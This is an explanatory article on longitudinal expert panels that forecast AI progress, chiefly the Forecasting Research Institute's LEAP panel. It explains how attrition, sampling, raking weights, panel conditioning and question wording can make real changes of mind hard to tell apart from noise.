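# Longitudinal Expert Panels for AI: Telling Changes of Mind from Noise

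## What a longitudinal expert panel is and why anyone would run one

A longitudinal expert panel is a survey that questions the same group of specialists repeatedly over months or years and links each person's answers across rounds. The group is called the panel, and each round is called a wave. Social scientists have long followed households and voters this way. Researchers have only recently begun to do the same with forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when machines will match human workers or how much paid work will involve AI tools.

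Interest in following individual forecasters arose because the older surveys could not show why the median forecast had moved. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median estimate in 2022 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly machines that outperform people at every task, by 2060. In 2023 that date moved forward to 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise policymakers to treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a real signal, because prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power moved the same way. Their appendix is more cautious, and leaves open whether the survey medians moved because researchers took in evidence of progress or because people tend to place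 such machines 15 to 25 years ahead of the year in which they answer. That habit explains the shift poorly on its own, since the 2022 median was 38 years ahead. But two medians cannot settle the question, and the shift could also have occurred because somewhat different people answered in 2023.

### Three survey designs

A survey given once to one sample can show what the group thinks at that moment, how much its members disagree and how unsure each of them is, but not how any of this changes over time.

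In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the same questions several times and draw a new sample each time. This design shows net change in the average or distribution of answers, but not which people changed their minds. It also mixes real shifts in opinion with differences between the samples. When samples are large and random, statisticians can calculate how big those differences are likely to be. But surveys of AI researchers depend on volunteers, usually a minority of those invited, and the mix of volunteers may change from year to year in ways that standard formulas don't account for.

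A panel surveys the same people repeatedly and compares each member's answers with their earlier ones, so a change in the average among those who answer both times cannot come from a change in who answered. The panel also shows gross change, which is how much individuals changed their answers, even if those changes cancel out in the average. But members drop out, taking part may alter what they think, and a panel recruited in 2025 contains nobody who entered the field in 2026.

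If ten forecasters give the probability that some event will happen by 2040, and give it again a year later, the average can hide how individual forecasts changed.

| Forecasters | First wave | Second wave | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Five other people | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Average of all ten | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Each wave contains five answers of 30% and five of 50%, so the average and the spread have not changed. Researchers who collected these answers without names would report complete stability, as would researchers who ran a repeated cross-section and happened to draw the same mix of answers. Researchers can see that all ten people moved by 20 points only if they link each person's answers across waves.

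The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose half of a large profession estimates 30%, the other half estimates 50%, and nobody changes their mind. A first sample of ten contains five people from each half and averages 40%. A second sample contains, by luck, seven people who estimate 50% and three who estimate 30%, so it averages 44%. The repeated cross-section shows a rise of four points, whereas a panel of the same ten people would have shown no change.

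### From new samples to a standing panel

For most of their history, surveys of AI experts used the first two designs. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys that had asked when human-level or general machine intelligence would arrive, the earliest published in 1972. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in a much-cited study. Later surveys put many of the same questions to new samples, mostly people who had published at the leading conferences.

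The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues combined a new cross-section with a follow-up of people who had answered in 2016. For the cross-section, the team wrote to 2,652 conference authors, received 524 responses and could use 296 of them in the forecasting analysis. For the follow-up, the team wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the researchers could match to their earlier ones. To the team's knowledge, nobody had recontacted respondents for an AI forecast before. The cross-sections of 2016 and 2019 put even odds on nearly the same year, while the forecast from the 49 recontacted people moved 14 years later, a shift that chance could have produced in so small a group. A 2022 survey by Zach Stein-Perlman and Grace made another matched comparison with the 2016 answers. Both teams went back to people recruited for a single survey, and most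 of those people did not reply.

Public statements are a poor substitute for a panel. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says in a blog post that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and generally do not update the ones they do make, so outsiders cannot see their views change.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a deliberate attempt at the third design. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched it in June 2025. Its funders include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which recommended $1,071,000 over two years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts and plan a wave of five or six questions roughly every month for at least three years. The respondents are experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with "superforecasters"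 (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting) and members of the public. The institute has kept close to the schedule. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and that a tenth, on the possible benefits of AI, followed.

Although LEAP surveys its experts monthly, it can't measure changes of view every month, because most waves cover a new subject. A change shows only when the same person answers the same question twice. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating old questions in the second year, and the first repeat came in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

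### What a forecast looks like

Expert surveys collect forecasts in several forms, and the form determines what a change in a forecast can look like. The simplest form is the probability that an event will happen. One LEAP question was whether, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The median expert answered 60%.

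LEAP asks experts to forecast quantities, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, as quantiles, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A single number would not show how sure the forecaster is. Forecasters think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below their 25th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below their 50th, which is their median, and a 25% chance of exceeding their 75th. For the question on work hours, the experts' median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Forecasters who grow more certain can revise a forecast by moving the outer values closer together without changing the median.

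Quantiles also let researchers separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from the disagreement between forecasters. Over the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in expert forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. That calculation needs only a single survey, but when experts disagree this much, it matters a good deal whether two waves contain the same experts.

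The format of a question can change a forecast. Zhang and colleagues gave some respondents a number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, and asked for the probability that human-level machine intelligence would exist by then. They gave others probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the number of years. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve in either format, but in one of the study's statistical models, respondents who were given probabilities had timelines 57% shorter. A forecaster who got one format in the first wave and the other in the second might therefore seem to have changed their mind by decades.

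Forecasts of when something will happen also have to allow for the possibility that it never will. In the eighth LEAP wave, the institute did this by first asking for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals across all mainly non-physical occupations. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked in which year this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answers for the three quartiles were 2039, 2050 and 2065. An expert who becomes more doubtful that AGI will ever arrive might lower the probability without changing the years, so anyone who compared only the years would miss the change.

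### What a revision contains

A revision is the difference between one person's forecasts of the same thing in two waves. It is a fact about answers, and the belief behind an answer is never directly visible. The usual way to express this in survey research is to treat each answer as a belief plus an error:

answer = belief + response error

Subtracting the first wave from the second gives

revision = (change in belief) + (change in response error).

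Updating is the change in belief. Response error is anything else that changes an answer, such as rounding, haste, a slip with the survey form, or reading the question differently on a different day. Murphy and colleagues warn of two sources of this error: ambiguous questions add noise to forecasts, and respondents have limited time for long surveys. Suppose a forecaster believes 35% in the first wave but writes 30%, and believes 40% in the second but writes 50%. The revision is 20 points, of which 5 are updating and 15 are response error.

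The changes in the ten forecasters' answers could have two explanations. Perhaps five of them met encouraging evidence and five met discouraging evidence. Or perhaps all ten believed 40% throughout, and each answered 10 points too low in one wave and 10 points too high in the other. Both would produce the same table, so a panel can show that individuals' answers moved without showing why.

LEAP's first repeated question raises the same problem with real people. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those answers with answers to the same question nine months later from the 264 experts and superforecasters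 who completed both waves. The averages shifted little, with the experts' rising by only 0.20 of a level, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, while 74% stayed within a level. The title describes the changes as updates, which is reasonable for the group averages, since unrelated errors tend to cancel when many people answer. That description is much less certain for any one person among the 26% who moved furthest, because a large error in either wave would put someone in that group.

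### The claim that panels separate updating from noise

In one sentence of their review's appendix, Sarma and colleagues state the hope behind this work, that repeated questioning of a consistent panel "may help distinguish genuine updating from noise" and may also help identify which experts update most appropriately when new evidence arrives. They give no argument for it, and the only work they cite on the panel is the LEAP paper of November 2025, which describes the design and reports three waves in which no question had yet been repeated. They also disclose that language models wrote most of the review's prose, under human direction and checking. The sentence is best treated as a hypothesis, and it combines two claims that need different support.

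To tell updating from noise, researchers need an estimate of the typical size of response error as well as linked answers. Two waves can't provide that estimate, because they give only one difference per person, which combines any real change of mind with response error. A third wave or a second question about the same belief can help, if researchers make some assumptions about how errors behave.

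Much then depends on whether that assumption holds. An error that stays the same from wave to wave drops out when one answer is subtracted from the other, so a panel can still measure the right amount of change in a person who always reads a question too generously. But someone who remembers last year's careless answer and repeats it will show no change, and will appear to have settled views.

The question must also mean the same thing in both waves, and the people who stay must not differ from those who leave in ways that affect their forecasts. The panel itself may cause some real changes of belief. LEAP members can compare their forecasts with other people's when the institute publishes its results. A member who then moves towards the group has changed their mind, but perhaps only in response to those results.

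Identifying who updates well requires all of this and a standard of good updating. One standard is accuracy once the outcome is known. Sarma and colleagues point to a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which systematic scoring picked out people who clearly outperformed the rest. But a forecaster can be accurate without updating well. Someone who starts at 90% and never moves will score well if the event happens, even if they ignored all the evidence. Someone who starts at 20% and climbs sensibly to 80% may have a worse score over the whole period. Judging the updating itself requires knowing what the person learned between waves and how far it should have moved their forecast. LEAP asks for written reasons with each forecast, which may supply some of this information.

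The other obstacle is that no expert has a track record on the arrival of AGI, as Sarma and colleagues stress, so any scoring has to rely on questions that resolve sooner. LEAP therefore mixes near and distant dates, with the earliest questions resolving at the end of 2025, and Murphy and colleagues intend to examine whether short-run accuracy correlates with particular beliefs about the long run. A strong correlation would show what accurate forecasters think about 2040, but a policymaker would still need grounds for believing that skill at one-year questions carries over to fifteen-year ones. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this can be assumed, and cite an earlier tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

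## Who is in the panel, who leaves, and what taking part does to those who stay

A panel can measure change only among people who agreed to join and kept answering. If they differ from other experts, or if taking part changes their views, their linked answers may be a poor guide to how expert opinion in general has changed.

### How LEAP found its members

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so Murphy and colleagues had to build a sampling frame, the list from which researchers choose whom to invite. They looked in four groups for people policymakers would be likely to consult.

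For computer science, the team searched a citation database and selected the 200 most-cited authors of AI papers published since 2012, plus 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers. It added lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highly at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The economists were mostly highly cited authors on AI, technological change and growth, joined by members of an existing panel of prominent American economists. In industry, the team looked for named contributors to leading AI models and for technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked up to five researchers at random from each. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

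Too few people responded, so the team widened its search in all four groups.

| Group | Initial frame | Full frame | Completed at least one survey | Share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

About one person in fourteen took part, and people in industry were the hardest to recruit. The panel's total of 339 experts is higher than the total in the table, probably because it includes people who came in through referrals. The team asked invited experts to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should help keep the panel from filling up with like-minded friends. This led to 172 more invitations. Referred people had to meet the criteria for another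 part of the frame or have a substantial citation record, a rule that excluded only seven of those who enrolled. Sorted by current job, the 339 were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists.

The superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The team invited 67 through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them, and 60 took part. For the public sample, it invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on earlier studies lasting several weeks, then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree. About 1,400 answered. Because the team chose people who had already stuck with long studies, the public sample probably loses fewer members than a random sample of Americans would.

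Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons can also win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. These times are probably too low, because the clock stops when someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up. At 44 minutes a survey, an expert earns about $227 an hour, which is generous for a survey but may mean little to a senior engineer at a leading AI company.

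### How respondents differed from the people invited

The experts who responded resembled those the team had invited in some respects. Half had more than ten years' experience, against 56% of invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, against 148,000 among those invited. The two groups differed much more in affiliation. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they will do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees.

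Both differences could affect forecasts. Murphy and colleagues count anyone who works on AI safety or existential risk as having ties to Effective Altruism, so the group includes many people whose careers depend on the view that AI may become very powerful. Lab employees know about their companies' unreleased systems. Some panel members skip questions because they have inside information, so the panel can lose answers from well-informed people.

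To correct such imbalances, the team uses raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each respondent a weight so that the weighted sample matches known totals for several traits. It adjusts for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. Suppose 100 experts respond, and their ties to Effective Altruism (EA) and to leading labs combine as in the second column below. The combinations are invented, but the totals are LEAP's. Of the 100 respondents, 28 have EA ties and 8 work at labs, whereas the weighted sample needs 14 and 18 to match the invitees.

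| Kind of expert | Respondents | After matching EA ties | After matching labs | Final | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties, at a lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| EA ties, not at a lab | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| No EA ties, at a lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| No EA ties, not at a lab | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |

The algorithm first halves the weight of everyone with EA ties, which brings their total from 28 to the required 14, and raises the others' total from 72 to 86. The lab employees' weights now add up to only 6.8, so the algorithm multiplies them by about 2.7 and lowers everyone else's. That pushes the EA total back up to 15.9, so the algorithm adjusts for EA ties again. After a few rounds, both totals are right to within rounding.

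LEAP weights its experts by raking on eight traits: years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, EA ties, lab employment and field. Each of the four fields counts for a quarter of the total. After weighting, 12% of the first-wave experts had EA ties and 16% worked at leading labs, close to the targets. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting did not substantially change any of their results.

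That is reassuring, but raking works only if respondents think like non-respondents with the same traits. In the example, four lab employees without EA ties represent more than 13% of the profession. If busy lab researchers decline the survey and those with time to spare accept it, giving the respondents more weight won't recover the views of the busy ones. LEAP also had not repeated a question when the team ran this check, so the check covers the level of forecasts but not how they change.

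### When leaving biases the measured change

Attrition, the loss of members between waves, makes a panel smaller and its estimates less precise. It biases the measured change only if the people who leave would have changed differently from those who stay:

bias = share who leave × (average change among stayers − average change among leavers)

Suppose a fifth of a panel leaves. The stayers raise their forecasts by 10 points on average, while the leavers, whose later forecasts the panel doesn't record, do not change theirs. The true average change is 8 points, but the panel shows 10. If the leavers had also raised their forecasts by 10 points, the average change among the stayers would be correct, even if all the leavers had been extreme sceptics from the start. Their departure would still shift the panel's average forecast.

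*Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from household surveys. When the head of a household loses a job, the family is more likely to move house and drop out of the survey. The families whose income fell are then missing, and the average change in income looks better than it was. The same could happen among AI experts. An economist who becomes convinced that AI is about to transform the economy may join a lab and no longer have time for surveys, or permission to answer them. Another may decide that the subject is overblown and lose interest.

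Weighting responses by fixed traits such as age, field and education can't correct this. It helps if, say, economists are both more likely to leave and slower to change their minds, because the remaining economists can be given more weight. But the economist who joined the lab may have the same age, field and education as a colleague who stayed, and differ only in how their beliefs changed. Nobody observed that change in the economist who left.

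Statisticians distinguish three situations. If people leave for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, their answers are missing completely at random, and researchers can ignore the loss. If leaving depends on earlier forecasts but not on the unseen later one, the answers are, confusingly, called missing at random, and researchers can use the earlier forecasts to correct the bias. If leaving depends on the unseen forecast itself, attrition is nonignorable, and researchers can't tell from the panel's own data how large the bias is.

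### How many members LEAP has lost

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. These percentages conflict with other counts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and most likely describe all respondents together. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts completed the second wave, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves, so the number of experts can't have fallen by more than 62, or 18%, from the first wave to the second. The losses that Murphy and colleagues give for each group also imply that expert completions fell by about 5% from the second wave to the third. The fall is 4% only when superforecasters and the public are included.

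LEAP later lost 7.2% of its policy researchers but only 1.7% of its economists. It weights the four fields equally, so these losses don't tilt the overall result towards economists, but the weighting doesn't show whether the policy researchers who left were changing their minds differently from those who stayed.

Completion counts are also an imperfect measure of attrition, because people may skip a wave and come back, and new members can replace old ones without changing the total. Matching respondents across waves is a better guide, and the Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 between the first and eighth waves. The early panel contained 399 experts and superforecasters, so at least 66% of those who answered the first wave also answered the eighth. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some of the 399 may have missed the first wave. The institute has published no completion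 counts with its summary of the tenth wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

This is good retention for an AI survey, since only about a quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2016 replied to the follow-up in 2019. Household panels can do much better. The Understanding America Study, an internet panel of about 15,000 people, loses 7 to 8% of its members a year, according to Franguridi and colleagues, though someone who skips only one survey would not count as lost.

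### How a median moves when nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical panel, nine experts give the probability that some event will happen by 2040. Their answers run from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, so the median is 50%. Before the next wave, the two most sceptical members lose interest and leave, and two new members join, one at 75% and one at 85%.

| Members in the second wave | Their forecasts (%) | Median |
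|---|---|---|
| All nine original members | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50% |
| The seven who stay | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60% |
| The seven who stay and two newcomers | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 70% |

The published median rises by 20 points although no expert has revised an answer, and a newspaper could report that experts had become much more confident.

A change in membership can also hide a real shift. If the two most confident experts leave instead, and the other seven each raise their forecasts by 10 points, the new forecasts run from 20% to 80% and the median is still 50%.

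### Three ways to deal with attrition

Analysing only matched respondents solves the problem in the nine-person example, because researchers compare the same seven people in both waves and find no change. The institute did this for its first repeated question, so newcomers can't explain the small rise it found among experts. But the result describes people who stayed, and applies to the original panel only if those who left would have changed their answers in the same way.

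In another hypothetical panel, whether members stay depends on their current forecast. The panel starts with 200 members, half with a low forecast and half with a high one, and some change their minds by the second wave. In that wave, 90% of those who now hold a low forecast answer the survey, but only 50% of those who now hold a high forecast do, perhaps because people who expect rapid progress take up more demanding work. That leaves 132 members, or 66%, about the same share that LEAP kept.

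| First forecast and second forecast | All 200 members | The 132 who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 70 | 63 |
| Low, then high | 30 | 15 |
| High, then low | 10 | 9 |
| High, then high | 90 | 45 |

The true share with a high forecast rose by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, but among matched respondents it rose by only 4.5 points, from 41% to 45.5%.

A common correction uses first-wave answers to estimate each person's chance of staying, then gives more weight to the remaining members of groups that lost more people. Here 78 of the 100 people who started low stayed, as did 54 of the 100 who started high, so each remaining low starter counts as 1.28 people and each remaining high starter as 1.85. The method assumes that answers are missing at random, which is false in this panel because staying depended on the second forecast. The weighted estimate is a rise of only 1.3 points, further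 from the truth than the unweighted one. Weighting on earlier answers is often sensible, but it can make the estimate worse when people leave because of what they have come to believe.

Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about the people who left. Researchers calculate the change twice, first supposing that all the missing people ended with high forecasts and then that they all ended with low ones, and report the range between the two results. In the invented panel, 22 low starters and 46 high starters left. If they had all ended high, the share with a high forecast would have risen by 14 points. If they had all ended low, it would have fallen by 20 points. The range contains the true change but doesn't show whether the share rose or fell.

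The same calculation gives wide ranges for LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact on society. Among matched respondents, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If all 399 early members had answered the first wave, 135 people's revisions would be missing. The share of the early panel that rose by more than one level could then be from 10% to 44%, and the share that fell by more than one level from 7% to 41%. It is implausible that all 135 moved the same way, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about people who didn't answer.

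### What a refreshment sample adds

Researchers can replace some of those assumptions with evidence from a refreshment sample, a group of new people drawn from the same population in a later wave. These people have not been through attrition, so their answers show the current opinion of the whole population. In the invented panel, a large refreshment sample would show 60% with a high forecast, giving the correct rise of 10 points from 50% in the first wave.

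A refreshment sample can't show who changed their answers, because its members didn't take part in the first wave. A net rise of 10 points could mean that 30 of the 200 members went up and 10 went down, or that 60 went up and 40 went down. Franguridi and colleagues explain the problem by counting unknowns. If a question has ten possible answers, there are 100 ways to combine a first answer with a second, and the chance of staying in the panel may differ for each. The two waves give only about 20 totals. The researchers therefore expect worst-case bounds to be uninformative even with a refreshment sample, so they add an assumption.

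Franguridi and colleagues assume that a person's chance of staying is the product of two factors, one that depends on the first answer and one that depends on the second. The invented panel fits this pattern, with a factor of 0.9 for people who end low and 0.5 for people who end high. Under this assumption, only one table of first and second answers for the full panel fits the data, and raking will find it. Researchers start with the table of matched respondents, which here contains 63, 15, 9 and 45 people. They scale it to match the first-wave totals of 100 and 100, then the second-wave totals of 80 and 120 that the refreshment sample implies, and repeat both steps until the numbers settle. Here they settle at 70, 30, 10 and 90, the true figures for all 200 members. LEAP uses the same algorithm to match the traits of its respondents to those of its invitees, whereas Franguridi and colleagues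 use it to reconstruct how people's answers changed.

The assumption is useful because it allows attrition to depend on beliefs that nobody observed. For example, people whose forecasts rose can leave more often than people whose forecasts fell. But it does not allow large changes in either direction to make people leave, because the effect of the second answer would then depend on the first. Suppose that 90% of the members whose answer stayed the same remain in the panel, but only 45% of those whose answer changed in either direction. Raking would then find about 27 changes of answer among the 200 members instead of the true 40, so the panel would underestimate how much experts change their minds, which is what it was designed to measure.

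Franguridi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that met its assumption. In one simulation, about 30% of members left, and the true covariance between the two waves, a measure of how closely people's answers go together, was 0.40. With 1,000 people, including 400 in the refreshment sample, an analysis that ignored attrition gave about 0.29 on average, and raking gave about 0.38. This shows that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but not how often real panels meet it.

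Their example with real people compares two waves of the Understanding America Study, between which 3,303 people stayed, 904 left and 3,180 joined as a refreshment sample. The researchers asked how scores on a numeracy test were related to age, education, depression and other traits, and whether those relationships differed between the waves. They found a significant difference only when they corrected for attrition. The correction also made the estimates much less certain. For instance, the standard error for the effect of depression rose from about 0.4 to about 1.5 points.

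The correction may have removed a difference in recruitment rather than the effect of attrition. White people made up about 76% of those who stayed and 64% of the refreshment sample. Race hardly changes from one wave to the next, and the people who left were about as likely to be white as those who stayed. So most of that gap must have existed before anyone dropped out, presumably because recruitment reached different people for the two samples. The method relies on the refreshment sample representing the original population, so any difference in recruitment can look like an effect of attrition.

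This is a serious problem for LEAP. New members have joined since the start, but people who enter through later invitations and referrals are not a refreshment sample unless the team chose them in the same way as the first members. Even a fresh draw from the original frame would consist of the small minority who accept an invitation. The frame also changes, since a list of the most-cited authors or of employees at leading labs will contain different names each year. The team would have to draw from the people who belonged in the frame in 2025 to study changes of mind, and from those who belong in it today to study what the field thinks now.

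### What taking part does to a member

Even if nobody left, a panel could become less representative of its profession, because answering surveys can change what people think or how they answer. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning.

Members learn about the subject by taking part. Each LEAP question comes with background information and, where possible, past figures. When the team asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told respondents that the current share was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study whose later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. First-time respondents see such information too, but someone who has completed ten surveys has seen it on dozens of subjects and may have read the news differently as a result. Members must also explain each forecast in writing, in 92 words on average for experts, and may discover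 as they write that their reasons are weak.

Members can also see what others think, since the institute publishes the results. On the question about a Millennium Prize Problem, the experts' median forecast for 2040 was 60%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 30% to 81%. If every respondent moved halfway towards the median, that range would shrink to between 45% and about 70%. Disagreement would have fallen by half without any news about AI or mathematics. Moving towards informed colleagues can be reasonable, but a reader who took the new agreement as confirmation of the old median would be counting the same evidence twice.

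The way the institute rewards forecasts could strengthen the pull. For questions that may have no checkable answer, Murphy and colleagues have considered scoring members by comparing their forecasts with other people's. They did not use such scoring in the first three waves. Depending on its design, it could give members a reason to predict what the panel will say instead of what they think will happen.

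Practice also changes how people answer. Someone new to percentile forecasts may give a careless range in the first survey and a considered one in the fifth. Someone who starts out careful may get bored and give careless answers by the tenth. If practice makes answers less erratic, forecasts will bunch together over time and look like growing agreement, even if beliefs have stayed the same.

Some of this is intentional. Murphy and colleagues want members to see how accurate they have been as questions resolve and to adjust their later forecasts. This should make them better forecasters, which is useful to anyone who wants the best available prediction. But it will also make them less typical of experts who aren't surveyed every month, so their changes of mind will be a worse guide to how the profession is reacting to events.

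### How newcomers could reveal the effect

A refreshment sample would help here too, because the institute could put the same question to established members and newcomers in the same wave. Both groups would have lived through the same year of AI news, so a difference between them couldn't come from that news alone. It could come from conditioning, but also from attrition, because the established members are those who chose to stay.

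First-wave answers can help separate the effect of attrition from the effect of taking part. Suppose that in the later wave established members average 50% on a question and newcomers average 42%. In the first wave, the people who later stayed averaged 41%, while the whole panel averaged 38%. The stayers were therefore 3 points higher before the panel could have affected them. If that difference remained constant, it explains 3 of the 8 points, and taking part explains the other 5. The calculation fails if people left because their beliefs were changing, since the gap due to attrition would then have changed between the waves.

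Small samples are a further obstacle. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison of 200 established members with 60 newcomers has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would probably miss an effect of 5 points. At LEAP's response rate of about 7%, the institute would have to invite more than 850 experts to recruit even 60 newcomers.

An experiment inside the panel would keep earlier attrition from biasing the comparison. The institute could choose half its members at random, show them the panel's earlier forecasts on a question just before asking it again, and compare their revisions with those of the other half. Random selection should make people who were already changing their minds equally common in both groups. The experiment would show how readily members follow one another, but because everyone could still read the published results, it would measure only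 the effect of a direct reminder, not of everything members pick up from the panel.

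## Writing questions that can be asked again

Researchers can compare a person's answers across waves only if the question stayed the same. Respondents react to the wording, but also to the definitions, the rules for deciding what happened, the background figures, the layout of the answer boxes and any reminder of what they said before. If any of these changes between waves, forecasts may move, and the data will look as if people had changed their minds.

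### What has to stay the same

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve a question from 2016 and still compare new answers with the old ones. The 2016 survey had defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team gave its new sample a less demanding definition, in which machines must collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The people it recontacted got the old definition and the old instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some of the new sample gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, while their recontacted counterparts gave them for 10, 20 and 40, as in 2016. The team also reanalysed the 2016 answers with its new method of combining forecasts, because a change of method can shift a group's result even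 if no individual answer changes.

Resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened, need the same care when the thing they refer to can change. One LEAP question is about the best score an AI system will achieve on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems. The criteria cover three tiers of difficulty and exclude a harder fourth tier that was then in preparation. If the benchmark's makers alter the original problems, the institute will try to commission a test on the version from April 2025. Without that rule, forecasters might lower their forecasts in a later wave only because the test had become harder.

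Background figures are easier to overlook. In the question on AI-assisted work hours, experts saw an early figure of 2%. Murphy and colleagues have since replaced it with 4.1%, the midpoint of the revised range. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the figure shown. Someone who expects ninefold growth would answer 18% after seeing 2%, but 37% after seeing 4.1%. If the institute repeats the question, it will have to show either a figure it knows is out of date or a new one that may change the answers by itself.

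Outright mistakes create the same dilemma. For a question on employment, the table shown to respondents gave the number of blue-collar jobs in May 2024 as 4.53 million, although the occupations listed add up to 4.18 million. The growth rate printed underneath, 2.67%, was right, but anyone who calculated it from the totals would have got 11%. Correcting the table would improve the question but make new answers slightly less comparable with earlier ones.

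Some background figures in a question should be updated to reflect changes in the world. But a panel member who hasn't followed the subject will learn of those changes from the questionnaire, and may revise their forecast while answering. Researchers who want to know what people believed beforehand can ask for a forecast before showing the latest figure.

### Repairing a bad question

Murphy and colleagues dropped one early question, on how much teaching time American schoolchildren will spend with AI tools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. They see the chance to improve questions before asking them again as an advantage of a long-running panel. Rewording a question this way improves the later forecasts, but they can no longer be compared directly with the earlier ones, and the team can't go back to collect 2025 forecasts for the new wording.

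One remedy is to use both versions of the question for one wave. Suppose the average forecast under the old wording was 23% in the first wave. In the next wave, a random half of the panel answers the old wording and averages 26%, while the other half answers the new wording and averages 31%. The estimated change over time is 3 points, and the estimated effect of the rewording is 5. Later waves can use only the new version. But splitting the panel makes both estimates less precise, and the 5 points are an average, so researchers can't subtract them from any one person's revision.

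### Why a change of format looks like a change of mind

Changing the answer format can affect forecasts much more than changing a few words. Zhang and colleagues found that timelines were 57% shorter among people who gave years instead of probabilities. If that average effect applied to a forecaster in 2019 whose probabilities implied even odds in 50 years (2069), she would have answered 21 or 22 years (about 2040) when asked for years.

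A panel that switched between these formats from one wave to the next could therefore show experts' forecasts for machine intelligence moving nearly 30 years earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. The error would not be visible in the data, because each person would have given a much earlier date. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only people who had answered in the same format in 2016 and 2019.

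Even the format of a probability can change the answer. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Few format changes will have such a large effect, but most real revisions are also far smaller than this difference.

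### Showing people their previous answer

Researchers who repeat a question can show each person their previous answer or have them answer without seeing it. Showing it reduces accidental variation, because people can consider whether anything has changed since they gave it. They may also notice mistakes, such as having typed 4% when they meant 40%.

People also tend to anchor on their old answer and adjust too little from it. A member who once said 35% and now believes 60% might answer 50% if the old figure is on the screen. Some people will also want to look consistent.

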